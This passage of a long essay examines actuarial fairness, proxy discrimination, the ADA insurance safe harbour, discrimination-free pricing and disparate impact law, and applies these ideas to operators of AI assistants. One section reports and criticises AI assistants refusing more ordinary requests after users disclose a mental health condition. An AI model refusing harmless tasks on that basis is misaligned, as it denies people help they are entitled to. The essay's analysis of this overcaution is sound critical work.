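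Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally does not specify the respect in which people must be equal. The insurer chooses expected cost. Someone else could choose need, and conclude that two people who need the same operation should pay the same for it. Both would be following the principle. Landes regards the choice as a question about how to divide the benefits and burdens of cooperation, which cannot be answered from actuarial tables.

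Another objection concerns the number itself. Frezal and Barry, on whose work Fröhlich and Williamson draw, argue that "the individual cost of risk" runs together an average cost to the insurer and a fair price for a customer. Take the 1,000 low-risk customers who each have a 2% chance of losing 10,000. No customer ever costs 200. Most cost nothing and about twenty cost 10,000. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation for one customer is

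√(0.02 × 0.98) × 10,000 = 1,400,

while for the average across all 1,000 it is 1,400 / √1,000, or about 44. The insurer therefore has good reason to treat 200 as roughly what a customer will cost. It is a fact about the insurer's position, and the customer's position is quite different.

A customer may also belong to several groups with different average costs, such as smokers, cyclists and people whose parent died young. The uniform price of 350 is an accurate average too, for the whole population. Fröhlich and Williamson make this point with calibration, a statistical test of whether predictions match average outcomes within chosen groups. A single price passes if the only group is the whole population. Insurers usually reply that finer groups get closer to a person's true risk. But *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) observes that nobody knows that true risk, and that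 this uncertainty is the basis of insurance.

An insurer still has to collect enough to pay its claims. If one group will cost more than another, someone must pay the difference, however little the averages reveal about any particular person. The fact that averages reveal little about individuals refutes the claim that customers pay "for their own risk", but it doesn't settle who should pay the difference.

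Legal scholarship also contains an egalitarian defence of risk-based pricing, which may be the most surprising of these arguments. It compares what people gain from being insured and treats their premiums as only half of the sum. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Suppose everyone in the pool would pay up to twice their expected cost, so 400 for the low-risk group and 1,000 for the high-risk group. Their gains are:

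| | Low-risk gain | High-risk gain | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One price of 350 | 50 | 650 | 600 |
| Prices of 200 and 500 | 200 | 500 | 300 |

The total gain per pair is 700 either way, but separate prices divide it more equally. The argument is that insurance works only because people pool their risks, so no member has a special claim to the gains. This defence does not depend on people deserving their good health or controlling their risk. Its supporters can also favour generous help for the sick, as long as it comes from taxes.

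The defence of separate prices depends heavily on what high-risk people can afford. Suppose they have lost their jobs through illness and can pay no more than 450. At a single price of 350, they gain 100 and the low-risk customers gain 50. At separate prices, the low-risk customers gain 200, while the high-risk group cannot buy at 500 and gains nothing. The defence assumes that customers differ only in their expected losses, but people with AIDS in 1990 often differed in other ways too. It is also based only on the benefits created inside the pool. An equal share of those benefits will not satisfy someone who thinks sick people are owed something before they apply for insurance.

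### The American safe harbour

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) prohibits businesses open to the public, including insurance offices, from discriminating because of disability. It has an exception that lawyers call the insurance safe harbour. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 12201*, the Act does not stop insurers from classifying risks in ways "based on or not inconsistent with State law", but they may not use the exception as "a subterfuge to evade the purposes" of the Act.

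That wording does not mention statistics, but the Justice Department still asked insurers for evidence. In 1998 a congressman wrote to the department about a woman who said a health insurer had turned her down because she had bipolar disorder and Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. Lee (1998), in *Americans with Disabilities Act Technical Assistance Letters*, replied that the Act may allow an insurer to charge more on the basis of legitimate actuarial data, but "not on speculation about the effects of a disability". He could not tell from her account whether the insurer had complied. The next year a man with a congenital heart defect complained that he could not get insurance that would pay off his mortgage if he died. Lee (1999) wrote that an insurer could refuse him only on sound actuarial principles or "actual or reasonably anticipated experience". The last phrase lets insurers rely on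 experience they reasonably expect but have not yet had.

If the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) finds that a term in an employer's health plan singles out a disability, it requires the respondent to prove that the safe harbour protects the term.

*Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999) tested whether these rules applied to the content of insurance policies. Mutual of Omaha sold two health policies with a lifetime limit of $1 million for most conditions. For AIDS and related conditions, the limit was $25,000 in one policy and $100,000 in the other. The company conceded that it could not show that these caps rested on sound actuarial principles or were consistent with state law, and so gave up the safe harbour, but it still won by two votes to one.

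In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha Insurance Company*, Posner (1999) held for the majority that the ADA regulates access to goods and services, not their content. A camera shop must sell its cameras to disabled customers on the same terms as to others, but it need not stock cameras designed for them. Mutual of Omaha had sold the two plaintiffs the same policy it sold everyone. It would have needed a defence if it had refused to insure people with AIDS, charged them more, or refused to pay for their broken legs. Posner's closest example is a psychiatrist, who may decline to treat schizophrenia but may not turn away people with schizophrenia who want treatment for another disorder in which the psychiatrist specialises.

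The Department of Justice had argued that the caps denied people with AIDS benefits that the policies gave to others. Posner thought accepting this argument would force federal judges to decide questions such as how many Braille books a shop must carry. He added that the McCarran-Ferguson Act would have barred the claim anyway, because judging whether the caps were actuarially sound would interfere with state insurance regulation.

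The psychiatrist example does not quite fit. A psychiatrist who declines to treat schizophrenia may lack the training, and a shop that stocks Braille books has to find and store them. Mutual of Omaha already paid hospital bills up to $1 million and needed no new skill to pay them for AIDS patients. Posner's better point is that insurers routinely excluded conditions that applicants already had, and the plaintiffs did not object to that. If an insurer could lawfully pay nothing for such a condition, banning caps would have protected rather few people with AIDS.

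Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, soon ruled similarly, upholding a policy that limited cover for AIDS in the policy's first two years, according to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's *McNeil v. Time Insurance Co* (2000). The federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in a life insurance case, reasoning that the safe harbour would make little sense unless judges checked whether an insurer's practice conformed to state law. Frey (2012) called the resulting protection inconsistent and urged Congress to amend the Act to cover the content of policies and protect only insurers that have calculated their own actuarial proof.

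Canada's Supreme Court required more than statistics from insurers in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992). Ontario's Human Rights Code let insurers distinguish between people by age, sex, marital status or handicap on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". A young, unmarried man complained about his car insurance premium, which was higher because of his age, sex and marital status. The majority held that such a distinction is reasonable only if it follows sound and accepted insurance practice and there is no practical alternative. Zurich still won because insurers at the time did not have the data to set prices differently.

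The second half of that test requires an insurer to look for a better alternative, which the American safe harbour does not. One weakness is that an industry may lack an alternative only because it never collected the data. If applied strictly, though, the test should become harder to pass as data improve, because an insurer that can measure how someone drives, for example, has less need to ask whether they are married.

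### Health insurance and genes

Congress eventually settled most of the American argument about health insurance with the Affordable Care Act. Since 2014 the Act has required insurers in the individual market to accept applicants whatever their health. Insurers in that market may vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, place and the number of family members covered. The Act also banned lifetime dollar limits on essential benefits, so an insurer could no longer sell the policies in *Doe*. These rules are close to what Daniels wanted, except that insurers may charge smokers up to 50% more. He favoured rewarding healthy behaviour but opposed penalising risky behaviour.

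The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, but it does not cover life insurance. A life insurer may therefore ask about a test for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, unless state law forbids it.

*No Solution to This Dilemma Exists* (Hoy and Ruse, 2008) gives a reason for treating health and life insurance differently. A person with appendicitis needs an appendectomy, and everyone can see roughly what it costs, but how much life insurance a person needs is much more subjective. This also affects adverse selection, because someone who privately learns that they carry the Huntington's gene can buy ten times as much life insurance but cannot use ten times as much surgery. In 2008 Britain addressed this by letting insurers ask for existing results of approved tests only on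 policies above £500,000. Belgium barred life insurers from taking genetic results into account, even good ones that an applicant volunteered.

Hoy and Ruse think accusations of discrimination will not settle whether insurers may use genetic test results, because people unlucky enough to carry a high-risk gene can object to higher premiums, while those without one can object to a ban. They look instead at the effects on everyone's welfare. As long as few people have been tested, they think a ban does little damage to the market and is probably the best policy. As testing spreads, they see a strong case for letting insurers use the results, at least for cover above some modest amount.

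It is not obvious why genes should get special protection when a heart defect does not. Fröhlich and Williamson describe how campaigners made genetic risk seem like everybody's problem by appealing to the idea that "we are all carriers of genes". They say the same appeal helped justify charging people for their "lifestyle". But some people's genes make it harder for them to stop smoking, so what people inherit and what they choose are harder to separate than either policy implies.

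### Where there is no pool

The argument from actuarial fairness requires someone like the low-risk customer who pays 350 for cover worth 200. The users of an AI assistant do not insure one another, so none of them is in that position. Heath's limited right to underwrite doesn't help the operator much either, because it is meant to keep a pool worth joining for all its members.

The egalitarian defence of risk-based pricing counts against an operator that charges all users the same price but refuses more requests from some of them. Suppose a subscription costs 20 a month and two users each value it at 30, so each gains 10. If the assistant refuses enough requests from the user with bipolar disorder to reduce the value to 22, that user gains only 2, while the other still gains 10. A higher premium for the sick lowers the premium for the healthy, but this user's loss of 8 benefits nobody unless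 the refusals prevent some harm.

Wanting to limit its liability would not bring an operator within the ADA's safe harbour, which protects insurers and benefit plans. The distinction in *Doe* is more useful to it. An operator could plausibly offer no therapy feature to anyone, just as a psychiatrist may decline to treat schizophrenia. Refusing to help a user with a spreadsheet because she has mentioned bipolar disorder is more like refusing to pay for a broken leg because the patient has AIDS.

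Frezal and Barry's objection is stronger when there is no insurance pool. An insurer that charges a careful customer too much uses the money to pay someone else's claim. But when an assistant refuses to help a stable user because people with the same diagnosis are at higher risk on average, the refusal does nothing for the user who is in danger. The operator can still defend a general rule by showing that it prevents more harm than it causes, including the harm of denying help to stable users.

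The demands for evidence also apply to operators, at least as moral standards, because Lee's objection to speculation and the Canadian search for a practical alternative do not depend on who pays the premiums. An operator that restricts people with a diagnosis should be able to show that the diagnosis predicts harm in the restricted tasks and that a narrower rule would not work. Yildirim found a modest rise in refusals after users disclosed a mental health condition. Those added refusals would be hard to defend by this standard where the tasks were harmless.

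Daniels's argument about opportunity applies only partly to assistants. Few people need an assistant the way they need a doctor, but the argument is stronger for someone who depends on an assistant to apply for jobs or to study.

An assistant's operator can justify some restrictions as being for the user's own good, which insurers rarely claim about high premiums. For example, an operator that declines to help a user in a manic episode empty a savings account can say it is protecting the user, and may be right. Because the same person is restricted and protected, their wishes matter a great deal, especially if they stated them while they were well. Their wishes matter less if the savings belong to someone else.

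## When a neutral signal stands in for a protected trait

An insurer can formally comply with most of the bans described so far by deleting the protected trait from its data. This often has less effect than it seems to, because other facts about a customer, such as a zip code, a shopping habit or (for a language model) a dialect, carry some of the same information. An insurer whose pricing model has no data on race or sex can therefore still charge people more because of them. Lawyers and statisticians disagree about which of these facts count as proxies.

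### Why deleting the trait does not remove its influence

Take an invented insurer with two groups of customers, A and B, of equal size. Members of A cost 100 a year on average and members of B cost 200. The insurer also records a yes-or-no fact about each customer, *z*, which has no effect on claims. But B makes up 80% of the customers with *z* = 1 and only 20% of those with *z* = 0. If the law forbids pricing by group and the insurer fits a model to *z* alone, the expected costs are:

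- *z* = 1: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180
- *z* = 0: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120

These averages are accurate, and nobody at the insurer needs to know why they differ. Members of B now pay 168 on average and members of A pay 132, so the difference in price is more than a third of the difference in cost. But members of A with *z* = 1 are treated worst, because they pay 180 for a risk that costs 100.

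Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, give the general reason. Write μ(*z*, *s*) for the expected cost of a customer in group *s* with characteristics *z*, and P(*s* | *z*) for the share of group *s* among customers with those characteristics. The expected cost given *z* alone is

μ(*z*) = Σₛ μ(*z*, *s*) P(*s* | *z*).

A model fitted without the protected trait *s* estimates μ(*z*), the average cost among people with the same *z*. That average weights each group's cost by the group's share of those people. The trait still affects the estimate unless it makes no difference to cost or *z* doesn't help predict *s*.

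Banning *z* as well doesn't help much when the insurer holds hundreds of other facts. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) argues that people rarely discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that regulators can usually prevent it by watching obvious candidates such as zip codes. But if software searches for any pattern that predicts claims, and a forbidden trait predicts them in a way that no permitted fact captures directly, the software will find a substitute for the trait. If a regulator bans that substitute, the software will find a less intuitive one.

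Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that the substitute may also be a combination of facts that each look neutral alone. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, call the extreme case a perfect proxy. They imagine software that predicts reoffending from a combination of facts so informative that adding race would not change anyone's risk category.

Correlation alone, though, is too loose a test for whether a fact is a proxy. Tschantz warns that an auditor who searched widely for correlations could label many features as proxies. The result would also depend on the area the auditor examined, since a fact might have no correlation with race across Georgia but a strong one in Atlanta.

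### What makes a signal a proxy

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), Hellman tests the main definitions on two cases. In the first, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information, and an insurer's software uses applicants' membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. This case is hypothetical, since the federal genetic statute does not cover life insurance. The second is "unintentional redlining". In the original redlining, financial firms deliberately refused to serve mainly Black neighbourhoods. In Hellman's case, a bank's software uses zip codes to predict who will repay a loan. It has no data on race, but it disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers.

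Under Prince and Schwarcz's statistical account, a neutral practice is proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and its usefulness to the company derives "at least in part" from that fact. One can test for this by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the neutral signal still predicts anything. For example, membership of a support group for carriers of a particular gene would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer knew who carried the gene, which would make it a proxy.

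They also show how to use the test to identify which trait a signal stands in for. Suppose a Facebook group campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. An insurer that charges the group's members more will probably burden African Americans disproportionately. But membership predicts claims because of the genes, and would predict them equally well after the insurer controlled for race. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk, not race.

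Hellman objects that this account does not cover redlining, because a zip code also reflects wealth and income and so would still help to predict repayment after the bank controlled for race. She reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that a signal predict *only* because of the trait, but they wrote "at least in part", which weakens her objection. If controlling for race reduces the zip code's predictive power, the zip code is a proxy for race to that extent.

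Whether the bank is discriminating by proxy then depends on what else it knows. If it has good data on wealth and income, race might add nothing to the prediction, and the zip code would no longer stand in for race. The bank could stop discriminating by proxy just by collecting more data, and still reject most of the same people. That may be the right result, but I doubt it would satisfy many opponents of redlining.

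The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson instead defines proxies by their history. As Hellman describes her account, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group. Johnson doesn't require the feature to correlate with the trait today. Zip codes qualify easily, since past discrimination plausibly explains much of where people live. Membership in the support group probably doesn't qualify, because people with a genetic disease would want to meet each other even in a society that had never mistreated them.

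Under the US Constitution, whether a neutral rule counts as discrimination depends on intent. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference because the legislature had not adopted it "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. By this standard, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, and software would almost never use one unless a person had told it to. Some statutes, however, do cover unintended effects.

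| Account | Genetic support group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz) | Proxy | Depends on the bank's other data |
| Explanatory (Johnson) | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional (*Feeney*) | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

Hellman doesn't think more examples would settle the disagreement, because each account describes a way people really use the word "proxy." She argues that people who ask whether a signal is a proxy want to know whether a decision based on it should require the same strong justification as a decision based on the trait. A company that uses a proxy in this sense has not necessarily done wrong, but it must meet the standard that would apply if it had used the trait openly.

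Hellman compares proxies for race to proxies in voting. If a club let its president choose who votes on behalf of absent members, the rules might call that person a proxy, but the arrangement would defeat the purpose of letting members vote. Recognizing this requires knowing what voting is for, and a correlation between the chosen person's opinions and the absent member's would not help. Hellman argues that identifying proxies for race similarly requires a view of what discrimination is and why race is protected.

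Philosophers disagree about both. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who consciously disregards race but unconsciously rates a Black applicant, Jamal, below a white one. If discriminating means taking race as one's reason, Jack has not discriminated, and only deliberately chosen signals can be proxies. If race only has to cause the worse treatment, he has discriminated, and all three accounts remain possible.

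Hellman favours the causal view. She also thinks traits such as race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is more likely to demean them. She therefore counts a signal as a proxy for a trait if the trait helps to cause the result and using the signal expresses something similar to using the trait itself. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets both conditions. A university's preference for applicants whose parents have no degree fails the second, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. Redlining by zip code is a closer case, but Hellman finds it plausible that it counts, because people know its racial history.

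Hellman's framework is more convincing than how she fills it in. A model could combine three hundred obscure facts into a near-perfect substitute for race that no customer would recognise. Such a combination has no public meaning, so on Hellman's view it might not be a proxy. But a prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of such a substitute is no better off for the facts being obscure. Davies and Douglas conclude that, on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong and depending on the facts, using a perfect proxy could be as wrong as explicit racial profiling.

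The idea of demeaning treatment also fits genetic discrimination rather poorly. A more natural reason to protect genetic information is that people should be able to take a test or look for support without paying more for insurance. Prince and Schwarcz count deterring socially valuable behaviour among the harms of proxy discrimination. If the protection exists to prevent that harm, charging members of a support group more is at least as bad as charging carriers of the gene more, because members can avoid the higher price by giving up the group's support.

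### Proxies that courts treat as the trait itself

European courts treat some proxies as equivalent to the protected trait. In *Dekker*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a decision based on pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy and sex are inseparable. The company's intention doesn't matter, and the company generally cannot justify the decision as it could justify indirect discrimination.

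In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) adapt this case law to software. They suggest that a claimant should show both that an input, or several together, is inextricably linked to the trait and that it significantly influenced the worse result. The second condition is needed because photographs of faces, for example, usually reveal skin colour, but a system that processes them might not use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

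Courts have not settled how closely the signal must match the trait. British judges look for an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the trait. Their standard example is *James v Eastleigh*, in which a swimming pool was free for people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men between those ages therefore had to pay when women of the same age did not. The rule was directly discriminatory, even though it left most men unaffected, because everyone it disadvantaged was a man.

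The Court of Justice has been less strict about how closely a signal must match a protected trait. In *WABE* it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Someone might also break that ban by wearing a large political badge, so the ban does not correspond exactly to religion. Yet in *Jyske Finans* the court refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth.

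Redlining would not meet even the looser version of the test, because people of different races live in the same zip code. A European claimant would therefore have to allege indirect discrimination, and the bank could try to justify its model. The genetic support group comes closer to meeting the test, but relatives and friends join too. An assistant that restricted every user who mentioned taking lithium would be harder to classify. Most people who take lithium have a serious mood disorder, but a British court may not consider that enough.

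A combination of inputs can also stand in for a protected trait, though this is harder to see. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Neither having attended the school nor being over forty is inextricably linked to sex, but everyone who meets both conditions may be male. Courts have not yet decided how many conditions they will accept in such a combination.

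### Measuring the overlap

A judge can examine a rule about pregnancy more easily than a score built from hundreds of inputs. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, therefore proposes to test only the output. His measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) log₂ [p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*))].

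Suppose hiring software recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Each combination of race and result then has a probability of 0.4 or 0.1, where independence would give 0.25, and the sum is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.278 bits.

With two equal groups and two possible results, the score runs from 0, where the result gives no information about race, to 1, where it identifies race with certainty. Swisher suggests that above a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits, the law should presume discrimination and make the company justify its system. The invented insurer's prices of 180 and 120 have the same 80–20 split, so they also score 0.278.

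Under this approach, claimants don't have to identify which input acts as a proxy. Swisher concedes that any ceiling is somewhat arbitrary, and compares his to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. But his ceiling of 0.1 bits is much more lenient. If the software recommended 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, it would fail the four-fifths rule badly but score only 0.067 bits.

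The score can also be too low when the affected group is small. If a group makes up 1% of applicants and the software rejects all of them while accepting everyone else, the score is 0.08 bits, which is still under the ceiling. Dividing the score by its maximum for that trait, as Swisher suggests, would correct this.

A single score can also fail to reflect a strong link that holds for only some categories. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for a census dataset of 48,842 people to find suspicious inputs. Sex and family relationship scored only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nearly everyone listed as a husband was male and nearly everyone listed as a wife was female.

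The measure's most serious weakness is that it does not account for why the results differ. If one group smokes more and a life insurer charges smokers more, the prices carry information about the group, just as they would if the insurer had used an irrelevant fact to guess who belonged to it. Swisher presents the measure as a test for proxies, but it seems better suited to finding disparities that deserve a closer look.

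### The discrimination-free premium

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, deal with the guessing directly. They keep each group's expected cost but replace the weights that depend on *z* with weights that don't:

μ*(*z*) = Σₛ μ(*z*, *s*) P(*s*).

P(*s*) is usually the group's share of all the insurer's customers. In the earlier example, the shares are equal and *z* has no effect on claims, so the price is now 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 whether *z* is 1 or 0.

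The correction preserves price differences that *z* itself causes. Suppose *z* = 1 means a more powerful engine, which adds 60 to the cost of a customer in either group. The corrected prices are then 210 for drivers with the powerful engine and 150 for drivers without it.

To make the correction, the insurer needs data on the trait it may not price by. Without that data, the insurer in the original example sees only that customers with *z* = 1 cost 180 and the others cost 120. It would see the same figures if the trait had no effect on cost and *z* marked an engine that added 60. The right prices are 150 for everyone in the original example and 180 and 120 in the alternative, but the insurer can't tell from this data which situation it is in.

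Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Insurance Pricing* that collecting protected data raises privacy concerns. Lim and colleagues cite extensions of the method for insurers with incomplete data on the trait, or none. These extensions may help, but they have to make up for the missing information with assumptions or data from elsewhere. A law that stops insurers from recording ethnicity therefore makes it harder to find out whether they are pricing by it.

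The corrected price is less accurate than the blind one. If the insurer priced by group, every premium would equal the customer's expected cost. The blind price is wrong by 20 for 80% of customers and by 80 for the rest, a typical (root-mean-square) error of

√(0.8 × 20² + 0.2 × 80²) = 40.

The corrected price is wrong by 50 for everyone. An insurer that adopted it alone could lose money, because a rival could offer customers with *z* = 0 a price of 120, leaving the first insurer with customers who cost 180 and pay 150. The correction is therefore safer as a rule for the whole market than as one company's policy.

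The correction can also mean that the insurer's revenue no longer matches its costs. In the original example, the prices bring in 150 per customer, which is the average cost. Suppose that members of B with *z* = 1 cost 300 and everyone else costs the same as before. The average cost is then 190, but the corrected prices of 200 and 150 bring in only 175 per customer. The insurer would have to add a surcharge or choose other weights, as the formula allows. Weighting B at 60% would give prices of 220 and 160, which bring in 190 per customer.

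Some regulators instead require each rating factor to affect risk in its own right, as the European Commission's guidelines on sex do. Lindholm and colleagues show that, under certain causal assumptions, their price reflects only the direct effect of *z* on claims. But insurers rarely know all the causes of claims, and a strict causal requirement would leave them with fewer factors and less accurate prices. The correction is easier to apply because it works on factors that merely predict claims.

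### Fairness criteria that conflict

Research on machine learning has produced three common tests of fairness between groups, which Lim and colleagues define for insurance. Demographic parity requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group. Equalised odds requires premiums to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same actual losses, such as those who made no claim. Predictive parity requires losses to have the same distribution in every group among people who pay the same premium.

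Here is how the prices in the original example fare:

| Pricing method | A pays on average | B pays on average | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| By group | 100 | 200 | No | No | Yes |
| Blind to group | 132 | 168 | No | No | No |
| Corrected | 150 | 150 | Yes | Yes | No |

Removing the protected trait meets none of the fairness criteria. Predictive parity is close to actuarial fairness applied to groups, so it is not very surprising that it favours openly charging people by group, which the Supreme Court forbade employers to do in *Manhart*.

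When the groups' average costs differ, no pricing scheme can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. If one did, the same proportion of each group would pay each price, and at each price the two groups would cost the same on average. Their overall average costs would then have to be equal, but here they are 100 and 200. A regulator cannot enforce both criteria unless it also changes the risks.

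The corrected price meets demographic parity in the table only because everyone pays 150. In the version with the powerful engine, members of B drive one more often, so they pay 198 on average, compared with 162 for A. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) found an example in which their price met none of the three criteria, and called this puzzling. It seems less puzzling given that the criteria compare outcomes across groups, while the correction stops an insurer from using *z* to guess someone's group.

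Demographic parity has a serious drawback in insurance. Lindholm and colleagues point out that if one group smokes more, an insurer that must satisfy demographic parity cannot fully charge smokers for their extra risk. Non-smokers then subsidise smokers, including smokers in the group the rule was not meant to help.

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) prove in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* that an insurer can make its price classes more alike in group membership without losing accuracy, but only up to a point. In the original example, any mixing reduces accuracy, because perfectly accurate prices need one class containing only A and another containing only B. The two classes based on *z* are more mixed and have a typical error of 40, and a single class for everyone has an error of 50. The insurer's customers may also differ from the population that a regulator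 cares about, so a tariff can look balanced for one and not for the other.

### Audits of real prices

Auditors usually have much less information than these calculations require. In a 2007 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission examined one suspected proxy, the credit-based insurance scores that car insurers use to predict claims. Black and Hispanic consumers had lower scores on average, but the scores still predicted claims strongly after controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The Commission concluded that the scores had little effect as a proxy for race and ethnicity. On Johnson's historical account, this finding would not rule out proxy discrimination, because past discrimination may explain why the groups' credit records differ.

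Colorado passed a law in 2021 requiring insurers that use outside consumer data to check for unfair results, and its insurance division drafted a testing method for life insurers in 2023. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) traces two kinds of test to the draft. One compares groups' premiums after controlling for legitimate risk factors, using a 5% gap as the threshold. The other checks for proxies, much as Prince and Schwarcz would, by adding the protected trait to a regression and measuring how much the coefficient on the suspected proxy changes.

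Huang and Hooker applied versions of both tests to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had published in 2017. The quotes came from 34 insurers across 923 Illinois zip codes, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average quote was $482 in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Quotes were therefore 35.5% higher in the first group of zip codes, while average insurance losses per vehicle were only 11.6% higher there.

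After controlling for local losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, the gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year, depending on the insurer. All 34 insurers failed because their gaps exceeded the limit of 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The result depends partly on that threshold. Huang and Hooker also used a ratio test that allows one group to pay up to 25% more, and the insurers with the smallest gaps, about 9%, would have passed if that had been the only test.

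To test for proxies, Huang and Hooker added a marker for mostly non-white zip codes and measured how much the coefficient on local losses changed. It changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves, for 16 of the 34 insurers, and by 22.2% at most. The usual statistical formula would have flagged no insurers, because it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same quotes. Correcting this reduced the margin of error by 92% on average and made the change statistically significant for all 34 insurers.

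The price gaps are stronger evidence than the proxy results. The local loss figure was a state average for 2012 to 2014 and the only rating variable in the public data, so a shift in its coefficient doesn't show that any insurer used that figure or anything else as a substitute for race. Still, some of the price gap may come from legitimate factors the audit could not observe, and insurers objected that the state average is a poor guide to their own losses. The data also describe neighbourhoods and one hypothetical driver, not what actual customers paid. Huang and Hooker therefore offer the audit as an illustration of their method, not as a judgment on any company.

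Their method would also shift the burden of proof to the insurer. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer passes if the data fail to show a gap, which is easy with a small sample. Under their method, it passes only if the data show that any gap is within the permitted limit, and an inconclusive result means collecting more data. A regulator with each insurer's own claims records could resolve many of the doubts about Illinois, but would still have to find out or estimate customers' race.

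## Liability without intent, from Griggs to the repeal of Colorado's AI Act

When a company's software treats one race worse than another, often nobody intended it to. Lack of intent usually defeats a discrimination claim under the US Constitution, as it did in *Feeney*. Some civil rights statutes also prohibit disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court first read a statute this way in 1971, and since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to undo as much of the doctrine as it can.

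### The three steps of a claim

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, Black workers sued over the requirements for better jobs at a power station in North Carolina. Duke Power had long confined its Black employees to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new recruits to its better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. The Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had not intended to discriminate, but still ruled for the workers.

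The plaintiffs in Griggs first had to show a disparity. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Under the diploma requirement alone, Black men would qualify at about 35% of the white rate (12/34), far below the 80% threshold in the later four-fifths guideline.

The company then had to show business necessity, meaning that its requirements were related to the work. It had never studied whether they were, and white employees without diplomas, hired under older rules, were doing the better jobs well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Burger later dissented in *Manhart*, but the two positions are compatible because Duke Power could have tested applicants for the jobs it was filling, while no employer can test when an individual employee will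 die.

The Court added a third step in 1975. Even if the employer proves business necessity, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. Congress wrote all three steps into Title VII in 1991.

Software could make the last step easier to prove. Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. A second model predicts job performance equally well but recommends 48% and 42%, a ratio of 0.875. An employer that knows about the second model and keeps using the first risks liability. Developers can often train similarly accurate models with different disparities, but a rejected applicant needs access to the model and its data to find such an alternative.

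Swisher thinks the test fails for algorithms earlier, at the first step. A worker must normally identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but if a model combines a hundred features, perhaps no single feature causes it. This worry seems overstated for employment, because the 1991 amendment lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, which describes many models fairly well. Other statutes lack this provision, so the problem may be more serious under them.

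### Which decisions the test reaches

Congress never passed a general ban on disparate impact. Each statute covers its own kind of decision.

| Statute | Decisions covered | Basis for liability without intent |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Jobs | *Griggs*, then the 1991 amendment |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Jobs, for people aged 40 and over | A 2005 Supreme Court ruling, with an easier defence for employers |
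| Fair Housing Act | Housing and related services | A 2015 Supreme Court ruling, by five votes to four |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Jobs, public services, businesses open to the public | Text on criteria that screen out disabled people |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Loans and other credit | A long-standing regulation, which the Trump administration has moved to drop |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes that receive federal money | Agency regulations only |

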